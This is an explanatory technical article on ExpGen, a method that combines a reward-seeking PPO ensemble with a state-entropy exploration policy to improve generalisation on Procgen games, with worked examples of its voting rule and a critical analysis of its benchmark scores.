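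PPO's entropy bonus applies the same formula to the probabilities of the actions at a given moment. In a corridor of eleven squares, an agent that starts at the left end and always moves right visits every square once in ten moves. Its action entropy is zero, but its state entropy is ln 11, or 2.40, the maximum for eleven squares. An agent that moves left or right with equal probability has the maximum action entropy for two actions, but it spends most of its time near where it began.

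Zisselman and colleagues call their network a "maxEnt" (maximum entropy) policy, referring to state entropy. *ELEMENT* (2024), a paper on exploration, notes that the term more commonly refers to action entropy, as it does in Eysenbach and Levine's result on guessing. ExpGen uses both, since the exploration policy's reward is based on state entropy and PPO adds its usual small bonus for action entropy, with a weight of 0.01.

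### Turning state entropy into a reward

An agent that sees images cannot count its visits to each state, because there are too many possible images. Zisselman and colleagues use distances instead. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates that states an agent rarely visits tend to lie farther from their nearest neighbours. The average logarithm of the distance from each state to its k-th nearest neighbour therefore tracks the entropy, up to a constant. This average has one term per step, so each term can serve as the reward for its step, and unmodified PPO can maximise the total.

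At each step, the method shrinks the 64×64 screen to 21×21 by averaging blocks of 3×3 pixels. It then measures the distance from this small image to every earlier small image of the same episode, and takes the k-th smallest. The reward is

r(s_t) = log ‖s_t − s_t^(k-NN)‖

where s_t is the current small image and s_t^(k-NN) is the k-th nearest earlier one. Zisselman and colleagues use k = 2 in all games.

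In Maze only the mouse moves, so the reward is easy to work out. Suppose the mouse fills one cell of the small image and its colour is 100 units from the floor's, on a scale from 0 to 255. Two images with the mouse on different squares then differ in two cells, and the distance between them is √(100² + 100²), or about 141. This distance is the same for neighbouring squares as for opposite corners of the maze, so the reward depends on whether a square is new and hardly at all on how far away it is.

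If the mouse returns to a square, some earlier image is identical to the current one and lies at distance zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is useless as a reward. The formula that Zisselman and colleagues give makes no provision for this. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, use the same kind of reward but add 1 to the distance before taking the logarithm, so a distance of zero pays exactly 0. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) does the same and gives numerical stability as the reason. With the added 1, the mouse earns the following:

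| Visit to the same square | Reward with k = 1 | Reward with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| Second | 0 | 4.96 |
| Third and later | 0 | 0 |

The added 1 also keeps the reward from turning negative. If colours ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the distance to a new square would be 0.55, and its logarithm without the added 1 would be −0.59. The agent would then get a negative reward for every step into new territory, and it could do better by ending the episode early.

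With k = 2, the policy is rewarded twice for each square, because after one earlier visit the second-nearest image still shows the mouse somewhere else. This suits a maze, where the mouse has to walk back out of every dead end. On training mazes, the exploration policy collected a reward of 17.5 with k = 1, 33.9 with k = 2 and 50.2 with k = 3. These scores are nearly in proportion to k, as expected if each square gives a reward k times.

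Seo and colleagues compare each state with a store of everything the agent has seen in training, so their reward shrinks as the store fills up. ExpGen compares each state only with others from the same episode. Reaching a new part of a level therefore earns the same reward at the end of training as at the start, and the policy learns to explore each level from scratch.

The reward does not distinguish useful novelty from other change. In BigFish, the image keeps changing even if the player stays still, because other fish swim across the screen. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that maximising state entropy can steer an agent away from information. In its three-state example, one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about how the world works. Every policy that maximises state entropy skips that action, goes to a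 random state that reveals nothing, and stays there. Such a policy gets a high score only because the paper measures entropy over many runs. ExpGen computes its reward within a single episode, so staying put would soon earn nothing, but it also does not reward finding out which world the agent is in. This matters little in Maze, where the whole maze is on screen and the agent explores only to reach a square where the reward-seeking policies agree. It would matter more in the two-switch example of the previous section, where the agent has to try a switch to learn what it does.

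### Memory, and a policy that avoids the goal

A single image of a maze does not show which squares the mouse has already visited, because the mouse leaves no trail. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) shows what a policy loses without memory. In its example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. A memoryless policy gets the same input each time the agent is in the middle, so the best it can do is pick a room at random, with equal probability. In half of all episodes, it explores the same room twice and never sees the other. Its visits are even when averaged over many episodes, and memory is unnecessary for achieving that average. But an agent gets only one episode at test time, and within one episode the memoryless policy does worse than an agent that remembers having been in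 the left room and goes right.

Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory always achieves the highest expected entropy within a single episode, while the best memoryless policy generally does not. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so practical methods have to approximate that policy. ExpGen uses PPO to train an exploration policy with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network layer that carries a summary of the episode from step to step.

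In Maze, the GRU was vital regardless of the number of training levels. In Jumper, it helped with 200 levels, but the benefit shrank with more. In Miner, it made no significant difference with 200 levels, but it did with more than 500. One possible reason is that the player in Miner digs through dirt and leaves visible tunnels, so the screen already shows some of the information the GRU would otherwise store.

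For policies trained on the game's reward, memory had the opposite effect. PPO with a GRU scored 9.5 on training mazes and 5.4 on new ones, compared with 9.1 and 5.6 without the GRU. ExpGen's reward-seeking policies therefore have no memory.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect of measuring entropy on single episodes. An agent trained to both reach the goal and have high entropy will take the same route every time, the longest one, because it passes through the most states. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues count this as a fault because they want an agent that keeps several good routes open in case one is blocked. But an agent that has to search an unfamiliar maze in one attempt needs a long fixed tour.

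The exploration policy learns to avoid the goal. Zisselman and colleagues did not change the games' rules, so touching the cheese in a maze still ends the episode, and with it any further exploration reward. In one maze they show, the policy visits every reachable square except the goal. The same incentive should teach it to avoid the spikes in Jumper, which also end the episode. Because this policy cannot finish a level by itself, ExpGen relies on its reward-seeking policies to reach the goal.

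### How well exploring carries over to new levels

Earlier researchers had used state entropy mainly to prepare an agent for later reward training in the same environment, so they had not tested whether exploration skill carries over to new levels. Zisselman and colleagues trained policies on 200 levels of three games, once for exploration and once for the game's reward, with four runs each. The table shows the drop in score from training levels to new ones, as a percentage of the training score.

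| Game | Trained to explore | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The 38.8% figure is close to the worst possible. A reward-trained policy that scores 9.1 on its training mazes would lose 45% if its score fell to 5, the score of an agent that cannot see.

A small gap can also mean that a policy never learned much. An agent that presses buttons at random has almost no gap in any game. In Heist, Keshari found that the same trained networks had a gap of 1.54 points when they sampled their actions and 0.71 when they always took the most probable one, but the second version scored below random play on both training and new levels. We therefore also need to know whether the exploration policy explores well.

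Zisselman and colleagues compared the trained policy in Maze with the right-hand rule, a well-known way of covering a maze. Under this rule, the mouse turns right at each step unless a wall or the cheese is there, in which case it goes straight, or turns left if it cannot go straight. The policy collected more than 90% of the exploration reward that the rule earns, and it covered the entire maze in about 70% of levels. They had no such rule for Jumper and Miner, so they compared the policy with a count of the cells it might visit. It reached about 60% of that count in Jumper and 80% in Miner. They think some of the counted cells are out of reach, so these percentages probably understate how well the policy explored.

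The 1.7% gap in Maze is probably an underestimate. In the test of different values of k, with three runs for each, the gap was 7.7% for k = 2, the value ExpGen uses, and between 12.7% and 19.7% for the other values from 1 to 10. Even 19.7% is only about half the gap of the reward-trained policy, so exploration still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the 1.7% figure suggests.

The exploration policy had the smaller percentage gap in all 16 Procgen games except Ninja. Those games include some in which adding exploration at test time did not improve the score, so exploring does not always help even when the exploration policy generalises well.

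### The hidden maze

Most earlier attempts to close the generalisation gap tried to make policies ignore irrelevant details of appearance, such as the colour of the fish in BigFish. Zisselman and colleagues applied an extreme version of this idea to Maze by hiding the walls and the cheese. The agent saw only a green spot marking its own position, so mazes could look different at the start only in where the spot was. A maze is still solvable this way, because the agent can find the walls by walking into them, and a policy with memory can keep track of what it has learned.

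Such a policy, trained with PPO on 128 mazes, reached the cheese in 85% of them. In ten runs, it never did better on new mazes than the random policy it had started from. The network had learned to recognise each training maze from which of its moves succeeded or failed, and then to follow the route it had memorised for that maze. In principle, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 128 mazes apart.

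A policy could therefore still memorise levels after their appearance was removed. In BigFish a good policy does not depend on which level it is in, so discarding the details that distinguish levels does no harm. In Maze the shortest route is different in every level, so any policy that takes it must depend on the level. The right-hand rule does not, because it works in every maze and uses only the squares next to the mouse.

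### Why exploring should be harder to memorise

Zisselman and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the exploration policy holding no information about the training rewards. A reward-seeking policy can store the particular behaviour that each training level's reward prescribes, whereas the exploration policy would be the same whatever the reward was. A known theorem bounds a learner's generalisation gap by how much information the learned policy carries about its training data.

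ExpGen itself exposes a weak point in the argument. A policy that steers around the cheese depends on where the cheese is, so it is not quite free of information about the goal. It may also hold a good deal of information about the walls. The argument doesn't rule out a network memorising a separate tour of each of 200 mazes, and the hidden-maze agent did memorise layouts when that helped it. Zisselman and colleagues leave open whether exploration is also less sensitive to changes in how a level is built.

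The theory in Ashlag and colleagues' paper supports the argument about rewards but limits the argument about layouts. They prove that maximising the game's reward plus a bonus for state entropy is equivalent to preparing for the worst reward within a certain range around the training reward. For changes in the environment's dynamics, such as a new wall, they prove only a lower bound on performance. They also show that no such bonus can reproduce the worst-case return exactly. If every state gave the same reward, the return would be the same under any layout, so the correct bonus would be zero. An entropy bonus does not depend on the reward, so it would have to be zero for all rewards.

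Their experiments were more favourable than the theorem. Agents learned to cross an empty grid from corner to corner and were then tested with a large wall in the way. Those trained with the state-entropy bonus reached the goal significantly more often than those trained with action entropy alone or with no bonus. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, action entropy alone had a slight advantage. The benefit of state entropy also depended on estimating it from enough episodes. In a second task, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a target and was then tested with a wall in between. With few episodes per estimate, the robot could do worse with state entropy than with action entropy, and its score without the wall hardly changed, so that score did not reveal the problem. All of these agents also trained on the game's reward and on a single layout, so the results bear only indirectly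 on a pure exploration policy trained on 200 layouts.

Other properties of exploration could produce the same small gaps. The right-hand rule is simple and local, and may be easier for a network to learn than 200 memorised tours. An exploring agent also sees more of each level than one that runs straight to the cheese. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that wider exploration in training gives an agent more knowledge to use in new environments, whatever it is trained to do.

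A later experiment by members of the same group separates some of these possibilities. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 200 levels of Maze and Heist, 20 games for each level. Some players saw the whole level, and others saw only the area around their character and had to search. A separate network then learned to imitate each group. Both networks received the full images, so they differed only in the behaviour they copied. In Maze, the players who had to search took 51.6 steps on average to find the cheese, compared with 28.6 for those who saw the whole level.

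On training levels the two networks had similar scores, close to the maximum. On new levels, the network that copied the searchers kept improving during training, while the score of the network that copied the fully sighted players fell. The searchers' longer games had given their network more data, so the researchers repeated the comparison in Maze with 4,600 games by the fully sighted players, which matched the number of steps in 2,000 games by the searchers. The network that copied the fully sighted players' direct routes still overfitted.

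This confirms that exploratory behaviour generalises better, with a different learning method and the same amount of data. It also shows that the behaviour can contain information about the reward and still generalise better, because these players did find the cheese. The result fits a weaker version of the explanation, that a policy generalises better the less its behaviour depends on the particular level, and the researchers prove a bound of that form for imitation. Seeing more of each level could also explain the result, since the searchers did that too.

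The same researchers found a limit when they taught a robot arm to push pegs into holes. They added random noise to the video that the human demonstrators saw, trained the robot on two peg shapes, and tested it on two others, a plus and an ellipse.

| Maximum noise | State entropy of demonstrations | Demonstrators' success | Robot, plus | Robot, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 100% | 20% | 17% |
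| 100 | 3.26 | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| 170 | 3.39 | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| 200 | 3.46 | 58% | 21% | 54% |

State entropy rose with every increase in noise, but the robot did best at the lowest nonzero noise level. At the highest level, the demonstrators failed in 42% of attempts, and the robot did little better on the plus than if it had copied people with a clear view.

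## The switching rule in ExpGen, step by step

At test time, ExpGen runs eleven networks side by side, ten reward-seeking policies and one exploration policy. The slides for a talk on the system, *ExpGen* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023), reduce the choice between the two kinds of policy to a flow chart with one question, whether the ensemble agrees. The full algorithm also has a random counter that keeps the exploration policy in control for a while, and the algorithm's results depend on how the agent counts votes.

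Zisselman and colleagues train the reward-seeking policies with ordinary PPO, without LEEP's penalty for differing from one another.

### One time step

The rule has two settings, the number k of matching votes that counts as consensus and a parameter α that controls how long exploration lasts. The agent also keeps a counter n, which starts at zero. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Each of the ten reward-seeking policies receives the current screen and samples one of the 15 actions from its own probabilities.
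2. The agent subtracts 1 from n.
3. If at least k of the ten sampled actions match and n is below zero, the agent takes the matching action.
4. Otherwise the exploration policy chooses the action, and the agent draws a new value of n at random.

The first subtraction takes n to −1, so at the start of an episode only the vote determines whether the ensemble acts, and the ensemble keeps acting until a vote fails.

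The exploration policy's memory also includes the ensemble's moves. In training, it contained only the policy's own moves, so a history full of the ensemble's moves may be somewhat unlike the histories the policy was trained on.

Only one action can reach consensus if k is 6 or more, but two can do so at once if k is 5 or less, for example when the votes split five to five. The published pseudo-code does not specify which of the two the agent then takes.

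### A short maze episode

Suppose a mouse starts at the left end of a corridor with five squares, A to E. At E, the passage turns upward to the cheese. Consensus requires six votes. The reward-seeking policies choose the correct move at A, B and E, but they are split at C, and most of them wrongly go left at D.

| Step | Square | Sampled actions | n at the vote | In control | Move | New n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
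| 1 | A | 9 right, 1 left | −1 | Ensemble | To B | – |
| 2 | B | 8 right, 2 left | −2 | Ensemble | To C | – |
| 3 | C | 5 right, 5 left | −3 | Exploration policy | To D | 0 |
| 4 | D | 7 left, 3 right | −1 | Ensemble | Back to C | – |
| 5 | C | 5 right, 5 left | −2 | Exploration policy | To D | 2 |
| 6 | D | 7 left, 3 right | 1 | Exploration policy | To E | 0 |
| 7 | E | 9 up, 1 left | −1 | Ensemble | To the cheese | – |

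At C the exploration policy goes right because the mouse has already visited the squares on the left. In step 4 the ensemble undoes that move. If exploration always lasted exactly one step, the mouse could move back and forth between C and D until the episode ended. Zisselman and colleagues call this behaviour "meta-stable" and added the counter to prevent it. In step 6 seven members again vote to go left, but n is still 1, so the exploration policy keeps control and takes the mouse to E, where the ensemble picks the right move.

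A fixed run of two steps would also have escaped this loop, but it would fail wherever the ensemble is wrong on two squares in a row. Any longer fixed run would fail in the same way on a longer stretch of such squares. With a random length, a run long enough to escape is always possible, though it may be unlikely.

### How long exploration lasts

The agent draws n from a geometric distribution with parameter α = 0.5, which is like tossing a fair coin until it comes up heads. Some definitions of this distribution count only the tails before the first head, so the smallest value is 0, while others count the head too, so the smallest value is 1.

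If n counts from zero, it is 0 with probability 1/2. The next subtraction then takes it to −1, and the ensemble can regain control. Any larger value leaves n at 0 or above, so the exploration policy acts again and the agent redraws n. Exploration therefore lasts one step with probability 1/2, two steps with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, with an average of two steps. The probabilities would be the same if the agent drew n once and counted it down, because a coin's earlier tosses don't affect the later ones.

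If the smallest possible draw of n is 1, the printed pseudo-code never returns control to the ensemble after a failed vote. Subtracting 1 from n leaves at least 0, which is not below zero, so the exploration policy acts and the agent draws n again at every later step. In Maze, after the first failed vote, the mouse would tour the maze and avoid the cheese until the episode ended.

Zisselman and colleagues do not state whether their geometric distribution counts from zero, as PyTorch's does, or from one, as NumPy's does. An agent that got stuck in this way could not have earned ExpGen's scores, so the released program must either count from zero or differ from the pseudo-code in some other way. Anyone who reimplements the pseudo-code with a sampler that counts from one needs to subtract 1 from each draw.

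The average of two steps also assumes that the ensemble agrees at its next vote. If the vote passes with probability q at each step, exploration lasts 2/q steps on average. When q is 0.1, that is 20 steps, and the short bursts join into something closer to the full tour that the exploration policy learned in training.

Zisselman and colleagues tried α at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to average runs of 5, 2 and 1.25 steps, and report that 0.5 worked best in every game. Runs this short can escape only small traps. Suppose the ensemble wrongly agrees to turn back on d squares in a row. To get past them, the exploration policy has to keep control on each of the d squares, which has a probability of 1/2 to the power d:

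| Squares where the ensemble turns back | Chance of getting past per attempt, α = 0.5 | Average steps lost before success | Chance per attempt, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 3% | about 115 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 4,000 | 11% |

These figures assume that the ensemble always agrees on squares where it is wrong. In practice, it will sometimes fail to agree there by chance, which gives the exploration policy extra steps. Longer exploration runs get the agent past larger traps, but they also take it away from squares where the ensemble was right, which may be why α = 0.2 did worse.

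### What the vote measures

The members sample their votes, so a vote can fail even when all ten policies are identical. Suppose every member gives left and right a probability of one half. The ten votes then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The votes split five to five in 252 of these, and at least six match in the other 772, so a vote with k = 6 passes 75% of the time. At least eight match in 112 outcomes, so a vote with k = 8 passes 11% of the time.

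The table gives the chance that the vote passes for several ensembles of ten.

| Members' probabilities | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give one action 90% and another 10% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 93% |
| All split evenly between two actions | 100% | 100% | 75% | 11% |
| All split evenly between three actions | 100% | 100% | 23% | 1% |
| Five are certain of one action, five of another | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
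| All split evenly between all 15 actions | 98% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The members in the second row have identical action distributions, so their mutual information is zero. Those in the fourth row form two equal groups that never choose the same action, and their mutual information is 0.69 nats. A vote with k = 8 hardly distinguishes the two cases, since it fails 89% of the time in the second row and always in the fourth. A vote with k = 4 always passes in both, so it does not distinguish them at all. Only k = 6 separates them reasonably well, with failure rates of 25% and 100%.

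The rule therefore treats randomness in the policies as doubt, and with a high k this matters even when the members are fairly sure. In the first row, all ten strongly prefer the same action, yet with k = 8 the vote fails on 7% of steps. On a straight walk of 20 such steps, the chance of at least one interruption is about 77%. In Maze, an interruption usually delays the agent by a few steps. In games like Jumper, where some objects kill on contact, one move by the wrong policy can kill the agent.

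### Several codes for the same move

A more trivial kind of randomness also affects the vote, because several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect in Maze. OpenAI's documentation describes the actions as button combinations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network trained on Procgen mazes, lists five distinct actions: the four directions and doing nothing. Each of these therefore has three action codes on average.

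Zisselman and colleagues define consensus as equality of the sampled actions, and they describe no step that merges action codes with the same effect. As described, then, two members that move the mouse left with different codes count as disagreeing. If three codes move the mouse left in Maze, just as three move the player left in Miner, and every member always moves left but picks each of the three codes with equal probability, the vote passes 23% of the time with k = 6 and 1% with k = 8 (third row of the table), even though all ten members are moving left.

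PPO's entropy bonus gives the members a small incentive to spread their choices in this way, because splitting evenly over three equivalent codes adds ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of entropy without losing any of the game's reward. LEEP's penalty encourages its members to settle on the same code, but nothing in ExpGen does.

ExpGen's settings suggest that the problem is smaller in practice than in this example. Heist also takes place in a maze, and Zisselman and colleagues found that k = 8 worked best there. If the members had spread their choices evenly over three codes in Heist, the ensemble would almost never have gained control, and the agent would have had to succeed almost entirely through a policy that has not learned to seek the gem. More likely, the members mostly prefer the same codes or the released program merges equivalent ones. Merging equivalent codes before the vote would be easy in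 Maze, but it requires knowing what each button does in each game, and ExpGen otherwise needs no such knowledge.

### Choosing k

A higher k makes the agent explore more often, and a lower k makes it follow more wrong actions. For example, if every member gives the right action a probability of 60% and one wrong action 40%, most members will sometimes choose the wrong action by chance, and the agent is more likely to follow them when k is low.

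| k | Takes the right action | Takes the wrong action | Explores | Share of ensemble moves that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 17% | 20% | 79% |
| 8 | 17% | 1% | 82% | 93% |

Raising k from 6 to 8 makes the ensemble's moves much more reliable, but it also gives the exploration policy control on most steps. If the odds stayed the same, the exploration policy would then act for about 11 steps on average before the ensemble's next move. Exploring takes time, and the agent still depends on the ensemble to finish the level.

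No value of k fully protects the agent from a mistake that all the members share. If each of the ten members gives the wrong action 90% probability, the agent accepts that action 93% of the time with k = 8 and 35% of the time with k = 10.

At the other extreme, k = 1 never triggers exploration. Any sampled action has at least one vote, so the vote always passes and the agent follows one of the ensemble's members. Zisselman and colleagues list k = 1 for five of the games, so if the program follows the published rule, ExpGen's exploration policy is never used in those games.

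With k = 2, the vote fails only when all ten members choose different actions. Even if every member pressed buttons completely at random, the probability of this would be

(15 × 14 × 13 × … × 6) / 15¹⁰ ≈ 1.9%

Trained policies favour a few actions, so they cast ten different votes far less often. If the agent merged Maze's codes into five actions, the ensemble would always meet the k = 2 threshold, because at least two of the ten votes would have to match.

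Zisselman and colleagues tried k values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 with ensembles of 4, 6, 8 and 10 members. Ten members worked best in every game, but the best k differed between games. So k is not a fixed measure of how much doubt justifies exploring, because its best value also depends on how random PPO's policies are in a game, how many action codes are equivalent, and how much a detour hurts performance.

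### What the rule ignores

The vote does not reflect how good the actions are. A five-to-five split between two equally short routes leads to the same response as a split between the route to the cheese and a dead end. At test time, ExpGen does not use the members' value functions or check the exploration policy's choice against the ensemble. If the exploration policy chose to step onto a spike, the agent would do so even if all ten members gave that action almost no probability. The only protection is that the exploration policy has learned to avoid ending the episode early.

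Zisselman and colleagues raise this problem for settings where one wrong action can be disastrous. They suggest, but did not test, adding an ensemble of advantage functions, which estimate how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behavior, and using them to weight the votes. The members should then agree that a dangerous action has a low advantage, and the agent would not choose it.

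The vote also doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier in the episode. If the agent has taken the ensemble's chosen action at a junction five times and ended up back there each time, the members' probabilities are the same for the sixth vote. The counter n doesn't change this, because it records only how long exploration should continue. Like the memoryless agent in the image-guessing game, the ensemble can repeat the same mistake until the episode ends.

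The same weakness allows one kind of back-and-forth loop that the random run length cannot prevent. Suppose the ensemble agrees on going right at one square and left at the next. The agent then moves between the two squares with every vote passing, so the exploration policy doesn't run and the agent doesn't draw a new n. Only a vote that fails by chance can break the loop, so the randomness of the votes helps here, and a stricter threshold frees the agent sooner. If every member gives its preferred action 90%, a vote fails about once in 670 steps with k = 6 and once in 14 with k = 8.

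## What ExpGen gained and lost on sixteen Procgen games

In 2023, Zisselman and colleagues tested ExpGen on all sixteen Procgen games in the easy setting. The networks trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played levels drawn at random from the generator. Each score is the average of ten runs with different random seeds.

ExpGen has two versions, one with an ensemble of ten PPO policies and one with ten policies trained by IDAAC, the best earlier method on Procgen, which Raileanu and Fergus published in 2021. IDAAC trains the policy and the value function separately and adds a training signal that discourages the policy from relying on irrelevant details of the image.

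Zisselman and colleagues used the originally reported scores for most rival methods. They ran the original code for LEEP and IDAAC themselves, but used the published scores for games where they could not reproduce them.

### Scores on new levels

The table gives the average scores on new levels. "Range" gives the two reference scores from Cobbe and colleagues, which are the score of an agent whose view is masked and the best possible score. k is the number of matching votes out of ten that ExpGen needs before it follows the ensemble.

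| Game | k | Range | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen (PPO) | ExpGen (IDAAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 8 | 3.5 to 10 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| BigFish | 8 | 1 to 40 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Maze | 6 | 5 to 10 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Jumper | 4 | 3 to 10 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 2 | 1.5 to 13 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Plunder | 2 | 4.5 to 30 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
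| CaveFlyer | 2 | 3.5 to 12 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Chaser | 2 | 0.5 to 13 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Climber | 2 | 2 to 12.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2 | 1.5 to 19 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Ninja | 2 | 3.5 to 10 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| StarPilot | 1 | 2.5 to 64 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| FruitBot | 1 | −1.5 to 32.4 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 27.9 | 26.2 | 28.4 |
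| BossFight | 1 | 0.5 to 13 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| CoinRun | 1 | 5 to 10 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Leaper | 1 | 3 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

ExpGen's best-known gains over PPO are in Maze (from 5.6 to 8.3), Heist (from 2.4 to 7.4) and Jumper (from 5.8 to 6.7). Maze and Heist give 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so ExpGen finished about 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, compared with 56% and 24% for PPO. If ExpGen finished every level that PPO finished, it also finished about 61% of the mazes and 66% of the Heist levels that PPO failed.

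With PPO as its base method, ExpGen scored lower than PPO alone in Plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and Leaper (4.0 against 4.9), and the same in FruitBot. The Leaper scores varied so much between runs that the drop is about the size of its standard error. The drop in Plunder is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Dodgeball, where the maximum score is 19, ExpGen scored 2.9 with PPO and 2.8 with IDAAC, while IDAAC alone scored 3.2. Zisselman and colleagues note that every method they know of does badly on Dodgeball, and that the game may need a completely different approach.

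"Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL" also claims that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP on all games, but the PPO version scored 4.0 on Leaper against LEEP's 4.4. In several other games, beating LEEP is weak evidence that exploring helps, because LEEP had not learned even its training levels. On those levels it scored 0.3 in BossFight, where a masked agent gets 0.5, and 1.9 in Miner, where PPO scored 11.3.

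### How far the scores are above chance

In Maze, PPO scores 5.6 out of a possible 10, but a masked agent scores 5. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each score so that 0% is the masked agent's score and 100% is the best possible score. PPO's 5.6 then becomes (5.6 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 12%.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen (PPO) | ExpGen (IDAAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 12% | 32% | 12% | 66% | 56% |
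| Heist | −17% | 15% | 0% | 60% | 57% |
| Jumper | 40% | 34% | 47% | 53% | 54% |
| BigFish | 5% | 10% | 45% | 13% | 45% |
| Dodgeball | 4% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Average of all 16 games | 31% | 17% | 50% | 42% | 58% |

ExpGen raised the average from 31% to 42% with PPO and from 50% to 58% with IDAAC, and nearly four fifths of the increase came from Maze and Heist. Zisselman and colleagues also report a probability of 0.6 that ExpGen with IDAAC beats IDAAC alone, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

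The zero point of this scale differs from random play because a masked agent still learns which actions tend to earn reward, for example that moving right is usually a good idea. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) treats a score of 0 as equal to a random policy. Keshari measured random play directly in eight games and found that it scores below 0 in most of them. In CoinRun it scores 3.28, which is −34% on this scale. Keshari argues that researchers should measure random play with the same program and on the same levels as the agent, for both training levels and new ones, instead of relying on published constants.

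This criticism matters most in Heist, where Keshari's random player scored 3.15 on new levels and the PPO baseline scored 2.4. ExpGen's 7.4 is about three times PPO's score but only about 2.3 times the random player's, so PPO is a misleading reference. Some papers, such as *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), make the problem worse by dividing every score by PPO's, which would give a random player 131% in Heist. Even so, ExpGen's gain in Heist is real, because its score is far above both references. Keshari did not measure random play in Maze, so the masked agent's score of 5 remains the best available floor there.

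Keshari also checked how researchers choose actions at test time, because a network that does well when it samples its actions can fail when it always takes the most probable one. Eleven of twelve published Procgen programs test on new levels, and all eleven, including the repository that holds IDAAC, sample the actions of agents trained like PPO. Nine of the eleven make no explicit choice where they run the test. Taking the most probable action therefore probably did not put ExpGen's rivals at a disadvantage.

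ExpGen's rule lies between the two. Each member samples an action, but requiring many matching votes favours the action to which the members give the most probability. Voting can therefore raise the score in some games and lower it in others, even if the agent never explores. Separating this effect from that of exploring would require the score of an ensemble that only votes, which Zisselman and colleagues do not report.

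Small differences between scores also depend on which levels the generator draws. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist with the same trained weights, the p-value of the difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 over three draws of levels. In a game where each episode scores 0 or 10, an average over 384 episodes has a standard error of about 0.24 when the average is near Heist's random-play score. Gains as small as ExpGen's 0.2 in CaveFlyer or CoinRun are hard to distinguish from this noise without many more episodes.

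The score also doesn't depend on how quickly the agent succeeds. In Maze, a mouse that finds the cheese after 400 steps scores as much as one that finds it after 20. Detours therefore lower ExpGen's score only if the agent dies on the way or exceeds the step limit, which is 500 in Maze and 1,000 in Heist. The same behaviour could be much worse on a robot that uses energy with each movement.

### In twelve games the exploration policy hardly acted

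If the program follows the published rule, the values of k in the main table mean that the exploration policy never acted in the five games with k = 1 and hardly ever in the seven with k = 2. Exploring could therefore have made a difference mainly in Heist, BigFish, Maze and Jumper, where k is high enough for the exploration policy to act often. ExpGen with PPO beat PPO in all four of these games, and ExpGen with IDAAC beat IDAAC in three and tied in BigFish.

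This means the rise from 24.9 to 31.0 in StarPilot, one of the other twelve games, cannot come from exploring. It may come from the ensemble, since taking the most common of ten sampled actions would filter out unlikely ones that a single policy sometimes takes. Some of it may come from differences in code, because the PPO scores appear to come from earlier papers. Such differences can be considerable. *Studying the Interplay* reports that a new implementation of PPG, one of the methods compared with ExpGen, scored about 10% higher on new levels than the original.

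The drop in Plunder isn't evidence against exploring either. Its k is 2, and ExpGen also scored lower than PPO on the training levels, 5.8 against 9.4. Either voting hurts in Plunder, or the ensemble's members had learned the game less well than the PPO agents.

Besides narrowing the generalisation gap, ExpGen changed the scores on training levels. In Heist it raised the training score from 6.1 to 9.4, so exploring helped the agent out of mistakes that PPO makes even on levels it has practised. In Jumper it lowered the training score from 8.6 to 7.9 but raised the score on new levels, which fits the idea that detours waste opportunities on a level the agent already knows.

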